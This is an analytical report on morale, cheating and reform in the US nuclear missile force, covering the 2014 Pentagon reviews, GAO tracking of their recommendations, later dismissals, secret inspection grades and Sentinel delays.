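In their 2014 review for the Department of Defense, Welch and Harvey found that missileers were proud of their work and considered it essential to national security. But they also found that crews tried to excel at alert duty so that they could become instructors, who stood far fewer alerts. Missileers believed that spending less time on a crew improved their chances of staying in the missile career field, and the reviewers thought considerable evidence supported this belief.

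A missileer gained little by standing more alerts, whereas pilots want to fly because that is how they earn responsibility. A B-52 copilot needs 600 flying hours, including at least 60 B-52 flights, to become an aircraft commander. An instructor needs 1,200 hours, 500 of them as a qualified B-52 aircraft commander.

Qualified pilots could also count tasks they performed on operational flights toward their required training, while missileers got credit only for tasks they performed under supervision in a classroom or simulator. Missileers took this as a sign that their commanders did not trust them.

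Low prestige is hard to separate from the pressure for perfect scores, because officers who wanted to get out of the launch center had more to gain from a high score and more to lose from an ordinary pass.

### The career trap

The Air Force combined missile and space officers in one career field from 1994 to 2013, according to Welch and Harvey. Lowther dates the merger to 1993 through 2009, when the missile force belonged to Air Force Space Command. Most officers expected to serve on a missile crew first and then move to space work. Lowther recalled that people who wanted promotion commonly said, "If you're not in space, you're not in the race."

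The merger let missileers move into space jobs, but it also encouraged the most ambitious to leave before they had much experience. Moving became harder after the Air Force separated the two fields. The missile field could not keep everyone who wanted to stay, and the space field did not have enough openings for the rest. Yet when Welch and Harvey visited the bases, space was still the only official alternative for those officers. The Air Force later changed that guidance. Fewer than 100 officers a year needed another career, so the reviewers thought the service could offer them real choices.

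The separation cannot have started the cheating, because investigators found signs of it dating back to November 2011, when the fields were still combined by Welch and Harvey's dates. Uncertainty about careers may have made the job less attractive later.

### How bad was morale?

When the Malmstrom investigators held a focus group with 15 trainees at Vandenberg, "no individual wanted to be a missileer," according to the Associated Press. The group was small and its members had not yet stood an alert, so their answers are better evidence of the job's poor reputation among newcomers than of what the work was like.

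The RAND study is more useful, partly because the researchers did their fieldwork before anyone knew about the cheating. Carey, then the missile force's commander, had asked for help in November 2012, and the researchers had 90 days. They held 30 focus groups across the three missile bases, with 112 service members and 15 spouses. The service members also filled in a questionnaire about how often they had feelings such as tiredness, hopelessness and being trapped. The researchers counted an average score of 4 or more on its seven-point scale as burnout.

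The table compares launch officers with four other groups who worked in the missile fields. The last four columns use a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Group | People | Burnout | Enjoy the job | Job is important | Must be perfect | Bad idea to tell supervisor about problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch officers | 13 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Junior security forces | 20 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
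| Chefs | 6 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Security lieutenants | 11 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Maintenance team chiefs | 8 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

The security lieutenants and maintenance team chiefs served at the same remote bases and felt just as much pressure to be perfect, but they enjoyed their work, thought it mattered, and were not burned out. Isolation and pressure to be perfect were therefore not enough to cause burnout, at least in these small groups. The scores cannot show whether people burned out because the job seemed unimportant or lost faith in it because they were exhausted.

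Launch officers were by far the most afraid to tell a supervisor what bothered them. In their written comments, 12 of the 13 criticized leadership or the organization's culture and 11 complained about staffing, but only five criticized life at the northern bases.

Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a force of nearly 500 missileers, and unhappy officers may have been more likely to volunteer. The launch officers gave the importance of their job a middling score, which conflicts with Welch and Harvey's impression that crews considered it essential. The two reviewers mostly relied on conversations, while RAND's participants wrote their ratings privately. Officers may have been more willing to admit doubts on paper than to a retired general and a retired admiral.

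Air Force leaders received RAND's results soon after February 2013, almost a year before they disclosed the cheating.

### Misconduct at the missile bases

Courts-martial were 129 percent more common in the missile force than in the Air Force as a whole in 2011 and 145 percent more common in 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missileer Burnout?*. Hardison and colleagues also found significantly higher rates of reported sexual assault at Malmstrom, and of partner and child abuse at Minot, in some of the years they examined.

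They warned against reading too much into these comparisons. The missile bases had many young airmen on their first enlistment, and young people get into trouble more often. Commanders in the nuclear force may have prosecuted offenses that others would have let pass. One investigation into a ring dealing Spice, a synthetic drug with effects like those of cannabis, accounted for part of the rise in courts-martial. Minot's figures also included people outside the missile force. But the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) screened many of these people for trustworthiness, so the researchers would have expected less misconduct than elsewhere and thought even average rates would be worrying.

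The figures also say very little about launch officers. Malmstrom had at least 3,200 service members in those years and about 190 missileers:

190/3,200 ≈ 6 percent.

Misconduct could have been common on the base even if launch officers behaved no worse than other officers. The misconduct rates are a reason to worry about the missile bases, but poor evidence that unhappiness led missileers to cheat.

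### The missile community cancer study

Missileers have also worried that the underground launch centers made them ill. One participant in RAND's focus groups complained about the air there and said the crews had not heard the results of a radon study. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force dismissed health concerns in the missile force for years. The Air Force began investigating in early 2023, after reports that non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, might be increasing at Malmstrom.

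The results have changed as researchers added data. In early 2024, they reported higher rates of breast and prostate cancer. By October, they no longer saw a significant difference between the missile community and either the rest of the Air Force or the general population, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Update to Study Finds No Higher Cancer Rates in Missile Community*. In March 2026, they reported higher rates of testicular cancer and Hodgkin lymphoma than in other Air Force careers, according to the magazine's *Missile Cancer Study Finds Increased Rate of Two Cancers*. Air Force Medicine notes that doctors do not usually associate either disease with workplace exposures in adulthood. An earlier part of the study found no increase in cancer deaths.

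Air Force Global Strike Command described the cancer risk at the missile sites as low "but not zero," according to *Cancer Risk at Air Force Missiles Sites Low 'But Not Zero'* (2025). The Torchlight Initiative, a grassroots group, analyzed blood cancers in its own online registry and found that service members were diagnosed younger than the wider population. But joining the registry is voluntary, and people who fell ill young may be more likely to join.

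The higher cancer rates reported in 2026 justify further research but do not establish that the launch centers are the cause. They are even less useful for explaining the cheating, since the Air Force began its cancer study nine years after that scandal. The study is better evidence of how slowly the service responded to complaints about conditions in the missile force.

### Did these conditions cause the failures?

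The missile force had most of these problems long before 2013. In 2007 its launch centers were already decades old and its officers were leaving for space jobs, yet the Defense Science Board judged the force tightly focused on its mission. The board could have missed cheating that was already going on. But if its judgment was right, low prestige alone did not undermine the force's discipline, and something else must have changed or made the old problems worse.

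Other cases count against a simple link between low prestige or poor working conditions and the failures. The Charleston instructors cheated in a prestigious program. Depot and logistics workers, rather than missileers, made most of the mistakes that sent the fuzes to Taiwan. Barksdale's convoy crew worked in the same neglected bomber mission as Minot's but still checked the missiles.

Poorly supported units often did good work. Welch and Harvey found that most units passed their inspections and that people across the nuclear force gave up family time to make up for shortages. Investigators found no proof of cheating at Minot, which has the harshest winters of the three missile bases, though their search there was more limited.

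Low prestige explains who stayed in nuclear work better than it explains the failures. Missileers had good reasons to leave the crews, and bomber navigators with nuclear experience had below-average promotion rates. Each departure made it harder to find experienced people to teach newcomers and run the units.

Low prestige and poor working conditions may also help explain why people kept quiet. In 2009 the Air Force surveyed the missile force and heard complaints about equipment, time off and officers getting stuck in the same job. Staff at Air Force Space Command proposed remedies such as extra pay and a medal. By the time of the RAND study, the Air Force had changed some assignment policies but had not adopted the other proposals. Several of RAND's participants expected that study to change nothing either. People who have learned that complaints achieve nothing may be less willing to report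 a colleague, although RAND asked only about raising problems with the job. Fear of punishment and loyalty to friends could have silenced missileers even in a more prestigious force.

Low prestige most clearly affected funding and staffing. A mission with few powerful advocates is easy to cut, especially during a war. Under Strategic Air Command (SAC), a lieutenant colonel and three majors planned future missiles. By 2015, according to Lowther, one major did all that work as an extra duty. He also reported that repeated cuts had left missile squadrons without enough mid-level officers to guide the lieutenants.

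That shortage plausibly links low prestige to the Malmstrom cheating, because three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants. More captains and majors in the squadrons might have noticed the text messages or set a better example. But experience did not guarantee honesty, as the Charleston case shows.

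## What did the 2014 reviews recommend and change?

On November 14, 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel published the results of two reviews of the nuclear forces. He promised billions of dollars, higher ranks for the Air Force's nuclear leaders and a group of senior officials to check that the fixes worked. By then the Air Force had stopped using missileers' test scores to decide their careers and had approved hundreds of suggestions from its airmen. Most of the problems were familiar, and Larry Welch, who helped lead one of the reviews, had been describing some of them since his inquiry into the Minot flight.

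### Why Hagel ordered the reviews

Two senior officers lost their posts in October 2013, three months before the Air Force disclosed the cheating at Malmstrom. One was Vice Admiral Tim Giardina, deputy commander of U.S. Strategic Command. Iowa officials alleged that he used $1,500 in counterfeit chips at a casino near the command's headquarters, according to CBS News' *3-star U.S. admiral fired as No. 2 nuclear commander*. In May 2014 the Navy found him guilty of conduct unbecoming an officer, partly because he lied to investigators. He received a reprimand and forfeited $4,000 in pay but could stay in the Navy, according to ABC News' *Former Nuclear Admiral Gets Reprimand in Fake Casino Chips Case* (2014).

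The other was Major General Michael Carey, the head of Twentieth Air Force, who oversaw 450 missiles and 9,600 people. In July 2013 he had led an American delegation to a nuclear security exercise in Russia. A member of Hagel's staff complained about his behavior there, according to Time's *Is This Any Way for a Nuclear-Armed U.S. Air Force General*. The Air Force inspector general found that Carey had repeatedly been drunk and had often been rude.

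Officials stressed that Carey's removal had nothing to do with readiness or inspection results, according to the U.S. Air Force's *20th Air Force commander relieved of command* (2013). Neither officer had mishandled a weapon, so the two cases are weak evidence about surety culture. Carey's complaint over drinks in Moscow is more relevant. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former 20th AF Commander Drunk Rude During Russian Visit* reports that he said his group "had the worst morale" and that its leaders were not supporting him. He had asked RAND to study stress in the missile force months earlier, so he had good reason to worry.

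Hagel ordered a full review of the nuclear force on January 23, 2014, eight days after the Malmstrom announcement. He warned in a memo that "personnel failures" threatened public trust in the force (Carroll, 2014, *Hagel ordering full review of nuclear force*). He wanted an action plan within 60 days and a review by experienced former officials (Marshall, *Pentagon to Review Strategic Nuclear Deterrence Mission*).

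That first order concentrated on personnel. In February, after the Navy disclosed the cheating at Charleston, Hagel gave the internal review a longer list of topics, including training, testing, command oversight, mission performance and investment in both services (Garamone, 2014, *Hagel Signs Memos Laying Out Scope of Nuke Review Panels*).

### Two teams with different access

| | Internal review | Independent review |
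|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Madelyn Creedon, an assistant secretary of defense, and Rear Admiral Peter Fanta of the Joint Staff | Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, and John Harvey, a retired admiral |
| Deadline | April 30, 2014 | June 2, 2014 |
| Scope | Included readiness and other operational matters | Concentrated on leadership, culture, staffing and support |
| What the public can read | A three-page summary | The full report |

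The deadlines come from Garamone and from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Issues Directives for Nuclear Reviews*. The Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* reports that the two teams together visited every operational nuclear base in the United States and interviewed more than a thousand people.

Welch and Harvey led a team of ten, which also went to three Air Force sites in Europe. The members read earlier investigations, listened to people of every rank, and used their own experience to judge what they heard, which they could not always check. For example, nearly everyone they interviewed thought initial training had become less effective, but the team could not establish whether it had.

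The independent team was outside the Pentagon's management, but it had ties to the nuclear force. One member, retired general Robert Kehler, was running Strategic Command when Giardina lost his job. Four of the 13 unclassified reports the team reviewed came from Welch's own Defense Science Board task force.

The two reviews reached similar conclusions, but they drew on many of the same people. Lowther counted four sets of investigators at the missile wings within four months. The reviews' agreement is strong evidence that the complaints were widespread, but weaker evidence that the reviewers correctly identified the causes.

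### What the reviewers found

In their review for the Department of Defense, Welch and Harvey found that the weapons and everything that supported them formed only a "loose federation of separate nuclear activities," though officials often called them the "nuclear enterprise," as if one organization ran them. In the Air Force, at least twelve organizations shared responsibility for ten main activities, such as looking after warheads and test equipment. The Navy had something closer to a single enterprise for its missile submarines, but the reviewers thought it relied too heavily on its leaders' personalities and backgrounds.

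The reviews also described a "say-do gap," in which leaders called the nuclear mission uniquely important while the people doing it waited years for repairs. Missile maintenance crews took extra test sets to remote silos, hoping that one would work. According to *Independent Review of DOD's Nuclear Enterprise* (MacDonald, 2014), the three missile bases for a time shared a single tool for attaching warheads and sent it to one another by FedEx. The Pentagon said crews rarely needed the tool.

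Senior leaders could miss all this because the force kept meeting its targets. They received reports on the number of submarines at sea, missiles on alert and bombers ready, and those numbers looked fine. Airmen and sailors worked longer hours to make up for shortages until, the reviewers concluded, the force had no margin left.

Staffing reports hid the shortage of experienced technicians in much the same way, because they counted only filled posts. New maintenance technicians at the missile and bomber bases needed 3 to 12 months of training after they arrived, and could wait 12 to 20 months for it to start. They could also transfer after three years. The time left for qualified work before an airman could leave was therefore

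- at best, 36 − 12 − 3 = 21 months;
- at worst, 36 − 20 − 12 = 4 months.

Commanders could have lowered their units' readiness ratings to draw attention to the shortage, but they were reluctant to do so.

Creedon and Fanta's team sorted the problems by what leaders had known. Some were old problems that people had stopped reporting because nobody fixed them. More inspections would do little about these, because people no longer believed that a report would lead to a repair. Leaders had acted on others and made things worse. People at the bases knew about the rest, but senior leaders had never heard of them.

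### What Welch and Harvey recommended

The two reviews produced more than 100 recommendations, according to the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Hagel Announces Nuclear Force Reforms*. Welch and Harvey asked Hagel to meet senior leaders every three months to review progress. They also wanted:

- readiness reports to show how many qualified people a unit had;
- inspectors to report on how well headquarters supported the unit, as well as on the unit itself;
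- missileers finishing their first tour to name three possible careers and be sure of getting one;
- the services to stop applying the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) to guards, whose commanders already had to judge whether they were fit to carry weapons.

Beyond management changes, the reviewers wanted the Pentagon to track public statements that questioned the need for nuclear forces and to answer them publicly. They argued that crews noticed when their leaders left such criticism unanswered. Hans Kristensen had criticized Schlesinger's second report for similar advocacy.

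### What had not improved since Minot

Welch's 2014 findings can be compared with what his task force had asked for in February 2008.

| Request in 2008 | Situation in 2014 |
|---|---|
| An assistant secretary of defense for nuclear matters | Officials one level lower, at best, handled deterrence, along with other missions |
| One technical organization for the Air Force's nuclear systems | At least four program offices still shared support for the nuclear bombers |
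| Enough qualified people in nuclear jobs | Full staffing on paper, with serious shortages of experience |
| A way to make the lessons last | Attention "soon waned" |

The Air Force had made real progress in other areas. It had created Air Force Global Strike Command (AFGSC) and begun to put missile support under one program office. Welch and Harvey blamed the disappointing results elsewhere on the lack of a clearly responsible leader senior enough to change the culture and see the work through.

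Harvey wrote in USNI Blog's *The Independent Review of the Nuclear Enterprise* that earlier reviews had identified most of the issues, and that leaders had started to correct them each time but had not sustained their attention. Events at Minot fit his account. Welch's task force found in 2012 that the base's extra bomber squadron lacked a maintenance building, and the building was still under construction in 2014.

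Welch was partly judging how well others had followed his own advice, which may have inclined him to blame how they carried it out rather than the advice itself. But the Pentagon had not created the assistant secretary's post he wanted, and the Air Force had not set up a single technical organization, so the disappointing results are not evidence against those two proposals.

### The Force Improvement Program

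During the Pentagon's reviews, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of AFGSC, asked airmen what they would change. His Force Improvement Program began in February 2014 at the three missile bases. *Force Improvement Program team moving forward* (Pampe, 2014) reports that the program's teams interviewed 835 airmen and collected about 1,800 surveys, some from leaders and families.

The 69 team members included missile operators, guards, maintenance workers, submariners and people from the bomber bases. Junior airmen and officers interviewed their peers, then took their findings directly to Wilson and Major General Jack Weinstein, the head of Twentieth Air Force. This approach was sensible because launch officers had told RAND that it was a bad idea to take problems to a supervisor.

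The teams made nearly 350 recommendations. Wilson and Weinstein reviewed them over a weekend and approved 98 percent, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC continues progress on Force Improvement Program initiatives* (2014). In June the program moved to the bomber bases, where teams conducted more than 1,700 interviews and nearly 4,500 surveys, according to the command's *Force Improvement Program comes to 8th AF*. By September airmen had made more than 600 recommendations, according to Air Force Times' *Spotlight on nuclear force prompts ongoing reforms* (2014).

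The program mainly contributed practical detail. The Pentagon's reviewers had also noticed equipment shortages, but the airmen could say what they needed for a particular job. Lowther reported that the Air Force bought 95 four-wheel-drive trucks for missile and maintenance crews, replaced tools that were up to 40 years old, and gave guards warmer clothing and better rifle scopes.

The program did not examine misconduct, so it cannot explain the cheating. Air Force Times reported that commanders had approved about 95 percent of the larger set of requests, but this approval was "for further development" and did not mean the work was finished. Accepting nearly every request was a good way to regain trust, but it left the command with hundreds of commitments to fulfill.

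### Tests, training and pay

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Early 2014 | Monthly proficiency tests become pass/fail |
| May 2014 | AFGSC announces a new career path for missileers and a simpler Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) |
| October 1, 2014 | Extra pay begins for airmen in certain nuclear jobs |
| November 2014 | The first 25 airmen receive a new nuclear service medal; Hagel announces the results of the reviews |
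| July 28, 2015 | AFGSC gets its first four-star commander |

Under the pass/fail system, commanders no longer tracked scores or used them for promotion, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD, Air Force nuclear force reviews consistent with force improvement efforts* (2014). Lowther found that by early 2015 an extra monthly session in the launch simulator had replaced the test. Crews could make mistakes there without losing their qualification. Missileers still faced a formal evaluation every 15 to 18 months, with a written test, a simulator check and an observed shift in the field.

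The Air Force also moved instructors out of a separate support squadron and into the missile squadrons. Welch and Harvey had criticized the old arrangement because it made squadron commanders responsible for crews they did not train.

The new career path probably did as much as pass/fail scoring to reduce the motive for cheating. Missileers would spend three years on alert duty and then three as instructors, evaluators or flight commanders. Under the old system, a high score could help an officer get out of most alerts early, and the fixed term removed much of that reward.

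AFGSC stopped automatically suspending people under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) before medical appointments. It now treated airmen as fit for duty until it had a reason to decide otherwise. This addressed one of the reviewers' main complaints, though they had also wanted inspectors to stop auditing individual records.

The extra pay was modest, at $75 to $300 a month for people in eleven career fields and assignments, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF approves special pay for nuclear career fields* (2014). Extra staff probably mattered more. AFGSC received funding for 1,102 more posts, over 700 of them in the missile force.

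### How much new money was there?

Officials announced several sums, which cover different periods and organizations.

| Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $19 million | 2014 | First commitment to airmen's most urgent requests |
| More than $160 million | Fiscal year 2014 | Air Force money moved to urgent nuclear needs |
| $150 million | Fiscal year 2015 | The same |
| $5.6 billion | Fiscal years 2016 to 2020 | Planned Air Force increase over the previous year's plan |
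| About $8 billion | Five years | Planned improvements across the Defense Department |

Hagel gave the figures for fiscal years 2014 and 2015 in the Department of Defense's *Statement on the Nuclear Enterprise Review & Reforms*, but said only that the next five years would require "billions." Senator Jeff Sessions cited the $8 billion total at a March 2015 hearing, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015). The Air Force figure comes from Bradley (2015), in *SecAF*. It may include some modernization that the $8 billion does not, so subtracting it from that total may not give the Navy's share.

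The larger plan averaged $1.6 billion a year, about ten times what the Air Force had reallocated in fiscal year 2014. Congress still had to approve the money each year.

MacDonald thought it sensible to spend billions on maintaining existing weapons and helping the people who looked after them, but doubted that this would fix low morale. Hagel wanted to restore the prestige that nuclear work had during the Cold War, and MacDonald replied that airmen could see the Cold War was over. Her objection is strong against medals and higher ranks, but matters less for trucks, test equipment and technicians, which make the work easier whatever people think of it.

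### A four-star general and a review group

Welch and Harvey pointed out that the only four-star general directly responsible for the nuclear forces was the Air Force chief of staff, who also had to run the rest of the service. They therefore strongly preferred a four-star commander for AFGSC, as Schlesinger's panel had in 2008. Hagel agreed and also let the Air Force raise the head of its nuclear staff office to three stars.

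General Robin Rand took over Air Force Global Strike Command from Wilson in July 2015 and became its first four-star commander, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rand Becomes First Four-Star AFGSC Commander*. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said the promotion was crucial "because rank matters." But Rand was a career fighter pilot who had never served in the nuclear force, according to the Associated Press' *Four Star General Takes Air Force Nuclear Command* (2015).

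Hagel also created the Nuclear Deterrent Enterprise Review Group, made up of senior leaders from the Pentagon, Strategic Command and AFGSC. The Pentagon's cost and program analysts would report to the group every month, and the group would report to Hagel about every 90 days. He promised changes to inspections and less micromanagement, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Releases Nuclear Reviews* (2014).

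Hagel said previous reviews had lacked clear ways to follow up. That was not entirely fair, because the Air Force had set up its own oversight board in 2008 and the Pentagon's inspector general had counted how many recommendations had been closed. The new arrangement had the advantage of putting the defense secretary in charge instead of the Air Force, and of requiring analysts to measure whether a change had improved the force, not just whether it had been carried out. But it relied on the secretary's continued interest, and by March 2015 Ashton Carter had replaced Hagel.

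## Have the reforms lasted?

Much of what the Air Force and the Pentagon created after 2008 and 2014 still exists, including a four-star command for the bombers and land-based missiles. But the Pentagon has replaced its senior oversight group twice, and some of the shortages that reviewers found in 2014 persisted for years. Since 2017 the military has also kept inspection grades secret, which makes it much harder for outsiders to judge the force. The Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, because its replacement, Sentinel, is late.

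### Counting the recommendations

Congress required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, to check on the 2014 reforms in each fiscal year from 2017 to 2021. Pentagon analysts had counted 175 recommendations in the two reviews and a memo from the head of U.S. Strategic Command. They split these into 247 actions, counting a recommendation to both the Air Force and the Navy as two.

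The counts below come from GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2018) and two later reports with the same title, GAO (2020) and GAO (2021). The 2017 figures are calculated from the 2018 figures.

| Date | Closed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 77 | 170 |
| November 2018 | 151 | 96 |
| March 2020 | 156 | 91 |
| May 2021 | 165 | 82, including 11 awaiting final review |

The Pentagon closed 74 actions in about a year and then only 14 in the next two and a half years. It closed nine in the last 14 months of the series. At that rate, the other 82 would take

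82 ÷ 9 × 14 ≈ 128 months,

or more than ten years.

Officials said the pandemic had made senior meetings less frequent and delayed some closures. The remaining actions were also harder, because many depended on maintaining or replacing whole weapon systems, and officials expected some of this work to take decades. The slow pace is therefore weak evidence of neglect. The poor record-keeping is better evidence, because GAO found that many overdue actions still had their old completion dates.

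GAO last did a full count in May 2021. Officials later told GAO that most of the open actions either concerned long-term maintenance and new weapons or could not be closed until their results could be measured.

### Closed does not mean solved

The Pentagon's procedure was demanding on paper. Once the responsible service decided that it had finished an action, a working group used performance measures to judge whether the underlying problem had gone away. Two higher-level groups then reviewed the decision.

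GAO examined 56 actions that affected the guards at nuclear bases and concluded that a key measure for many of them, the command climate survey, could not show whether the reforms were working. The survey, a questionnaire about working conditions in a unit, had data entry errors, missing data and low response rates. The office that ran it had recently made improvements, but nobody overseeing the reforms had considered whether it was the right measure.

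In 2017 and 2018 a team led by Air Force Global Strike Command (AFGSC) reviewed the command's guards and found problems much like those of 2014. It recommended modern tools and vehicles, more officers and another look at how many people the units needed. These findings were better evidence, but the working group did not use them to update its measures. In fiscal year 2021 the Air Force had 4,636 funded posts for nuclear guards at its four main bases and another 527 unfilled posts, about one in ten of the total.

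The clearest example is a separate 2015 review of the communications that link the President to the nuclear forces. By May 2021 the Pentagon had closed eight of the review's 13 recommendations. Officials told GAO that they wanted to close four more because the Pentagon now had a process for working on the problems, but that not all of the problems had been resolved.

GAO's tracking of its own recommendations has a similar limitation. In 2021 it asked the Pentagon to reassess its measures regularly and to clarify who was overseeing the reforms. In guidance issued in 2022, the Pentagon told the services to review their measures every February, and GAO has since marked all four of its recommendations as implemented. Their implemented status confirms that the guidance exists, but it doesn't establish that the services now measure their progress well.

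### Three oversight groups in eight years

Hagel's Nuclear Deterrent Enterprise Review Group at first relied on the Pentagon's cost and program analysts to track the reforms. In December 2016 the Pentagon gave most of that work to the services, hoping they would take more responsibility for it. The analysts still set the rules and assessed whether each action could be closed.

In 2018 GAO reported that nobody had clearly defined the group's role. The Pentagon defined it in a charter in June 2019, but 19 months later it replaced the group with the Secretary of Defense Nuclear Transition Review. By August 2021 the new body had not met, partly because of scheduling conflicts. In 2022 the Pentagon replaced it with a nuclear-focused version of the Deputy's Management Action Group, a forum under the deputy secretary of defense.

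GAO warned in *Oversight of the DOD Nuclear Enterprise* (2023) that these changes put the continuity of oversight at risk and could leave senior leaders poorly informed. Officials had a reasonable defense of the first change, which was that the defense secretary had received quarterly briefings on nuclear matters since 2019, and that senior leaders gave these more regular attention than they had given Hagel's group. Two lower-level groups also kept working through at least May 2021, so the staff had more continuity than the names suggest.

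The loss of a planned monitoring system is harder to defend. Hagel's group had been developing a dashboard to track long-term problems such as staffing, culture and maintenance. The Pentagon dropped it because adding the necessary data to an existing computer tool would cost too much. By August 2021 the Pentagon had no substitute, although the 2014 reviewers had found that senior leaders did not know about problems at the bases.

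### What the Air Force and Navy have kept

Mission ownership has lasted better in the services than in the Pentagon's central offices. AFGSC still has a four-star commander, and Air Force headquarters still has a senior staff office for nuclear matters. Since 2015 the law has also required a deputy chief of staff to assess the nuclear mission periodically, so a later chief of staff who loses interest cannot drop that duty the way earlier leaders let the reforms of the 1990s fade.

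Some less visible reforms also survived. In 2021 the Nuclear Oversight Board, which Donley and Schwartz had set up in 2008, was still the Air Force's main forum for nuclear issues. The Navy assessed its own nuclear work every two years, as Schlesinger's panel had recommended, and had a working dashboard of the kind the Pentagon had abandoned. The Air Force no longer required separate Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) certification for its nuclear guards. It relied instead on the standards it used to decide whether any of its guards could carry a weapon, much as Welch and Harvey had wanted.

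These changes are real, but they mainly concern who is in charge and which rules apply, so they are only indirect evidence of how carefully people work when nobody is checking.

### The accident the reviewers never heard about

On the night of May 16, 2014, a Minuteman III near Peetz, Colorado, stopped working during a diagnostic test. The next morning, three airmen from F.E. Warren tried to find the fault and damaged the missile, which had a nuclear warhead. The damage came to $1.8 million, but nobody was hurt. The Air Force removed the missile from its silo and took the three airmen off nuclear work.

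Welch and Harvey were then about two weeks from finishing their review. An AFGSC spokesman later confirmed that the Air Force had not told them about the accident, according to *Air Force withheld nuclear "mishap" from Pentagon team*, a January 2016 Associated Press report carried by CBS News. He said the accident was still under investigation when they visited the missile bases. The investigation was a good reason not to give them a cause, but the Air Force could still have told them that a missile had been damaged.

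The accident bore directly on the reviewers' concern about a shortage of experienced maintenance technicians. A summary of the accident report found that the team's chief "lacked the necessary proficiency level" to foresee what his actions would do. He had also departed from the technical instructions. Air Force Global Strike Command, however, described him as properly trained for the task. Both statements could be true, since a technician can complete the training and still have too little experience to recognize danger. The Air Force classified the full report, so outsiders cannot check.

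Hans Kristensen asked what other accidents the reviewers might have missed. There is no public evidence of others, but the omission weakens any claim that the 2014 reviews gave Hagel a complete account.

The Air Force did share the lessons of this accident more widely than those of the Minot flight. It strengthened the instructions, changed the training and told the other missile wings what had led to the accident.

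### Later misconduct and dismissals

In 2016 investigators broke up an LSD ring at F.E. Warren, according to WSVN's *Air Force relieves 6 officers at nuclear base after lapses*. Drug use had already led investigators to the cheating at Malmstrom, so this was the second drug scandal at a missile base in three years.

The dismissals in that headline took place at Minot in February 2023. The six officers included two commanders, one of whom led the 5th Mission Support Group. Major General Andrew Gebara, the head of Eighth Air Force, said the decisions were necessary to maintain "very high standards" in units that support the nuclear mission, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). The Air Force gave no details at the time, but a spokesman mentioned its "disciplined inspection protocols" and said, "we expect 100% compliance," which suggests that the officers' units had done badly in an inspection.

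A commander had used much the same words after the failed inspections at Kirtland in 2009. The spokesman did not distinguish critical tasks from minor ones, so the Air Force apparently still held to the zero-defects standard that Welch and Harvey had criticized, at least in how it talked about inspections.

Two more commanders at the missile bases have since lost their posts. In November 2024 the Air Force removed the colonel in charge of all missile maintenance at Malmstrom after an investigation, citing a "loss of trust and confidence" in his ability to command, according to *Air Force Commander of Nuclear Missile Maintenance at Malmstrom Fired After Investigation* (2024).

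In December 2025 the commander of a security squadron at F.E. Warren asked to leave his post after a "professional disagreement" over his unit's actions. His squadron protected convoys and maintenance work in the missile fields. His removal followed several deaths connected with airmen at the base, according to *Security squadron commander relieved of duty after airmen fatalities* (Stassis, 2025). The base did not explain the disagreement or why he felt uncomfortable staying.

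These cases show no clear trend. None is known to have involved a lost warhead or a mistaken shipment. A dismissal can mean that a unit performed badly or that senior officers have become quicker to act. A period without such cases would not necessarily be reassuring either, since perfect inspection results preceded the Minot flight.

### Secret inspection grades

For decades, the public could learn whether a unit had passed a nuclear surety inspection, until the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised their inspection rules on March 10, 2017. Aftergood (2017) reported in *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections* that every grade was now classified, including a pass. Units could no longer mention the grades in awards or decorations.

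The change became public only in June, through a notice on an Air Force personnel website. The secret internal review of 2014 had recommended that the Air Force adopt the Navy's stricter policy, according to CBS News' *AP: U.S. nuclear inspection results now concealed*. One of the reforms that followed the scandals therefore made similar failures harder for the public to discover.

Officials argued that the grades could help an enemy find weaknesses. Details of a failure might well help, but only a "pass" or "fail" reveals little, and the Pentagon never claimed that publishing results had compromised security. Kristensen thought the change was a convenient way to hide embarrassing failures. Hagel did not comment directly on the decision but told the Associated Press that officials should classify information "only when absolutely necessary."

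Although the grades measured surety culture poorly, they gave Associated Press reporters a starting point for their 2013 and 2014 stories about the missile force, and those stories helped persuade Hagel to order a review. Secrecy may give commanders slightly less reason to treat the inspection as the mission, because they cannot cite a grade in an officer's performance report. But senior officers still know the results, and the 2023 dismissals suggest that careers still depend on them.

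Congress and the Pentagon can still see the inspection grades, but outsiders cannot tell whether units now fail more often or less often than in 2013, or whether a dismissal followed a dangerous lapse or a paperwork error.

### Running two missile systems

The Air Force first deployed the Minuteman III in 1970 and expected it to last ten years. It had planned to retire the last ones in 2036 and to begin converting silos for Sentinel in fiscal year 2025. But in January 2024, it told Congress that Sentinel's costs had risen far enough to trigger a review required by law. The Pentagon let the program continue but ordered the Air Force to restructure it, and the conversion went on hold.

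By February 2026, the Sentinel ICBM program's estimated cost was at least $141 billion. The missile's first flight had slipped about four years, to March 2028, and its software was behind schedule, according to Defense News' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*.

Once the conversion starts, each missile wing will have to operate both systems. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) describes how the Air Force plans to divide the work. Its staffing estimates date from January 2025.

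| Group | Missile system | Extra people at the peak | Expected peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch officers | One or the other | 19 percent | Fiscal year 2028 |
| Maintenance crews | One or the other | 10 percent | Fiscal year 2029 |
| Guards | Both | 5 percent | Fiscal year 2030 |

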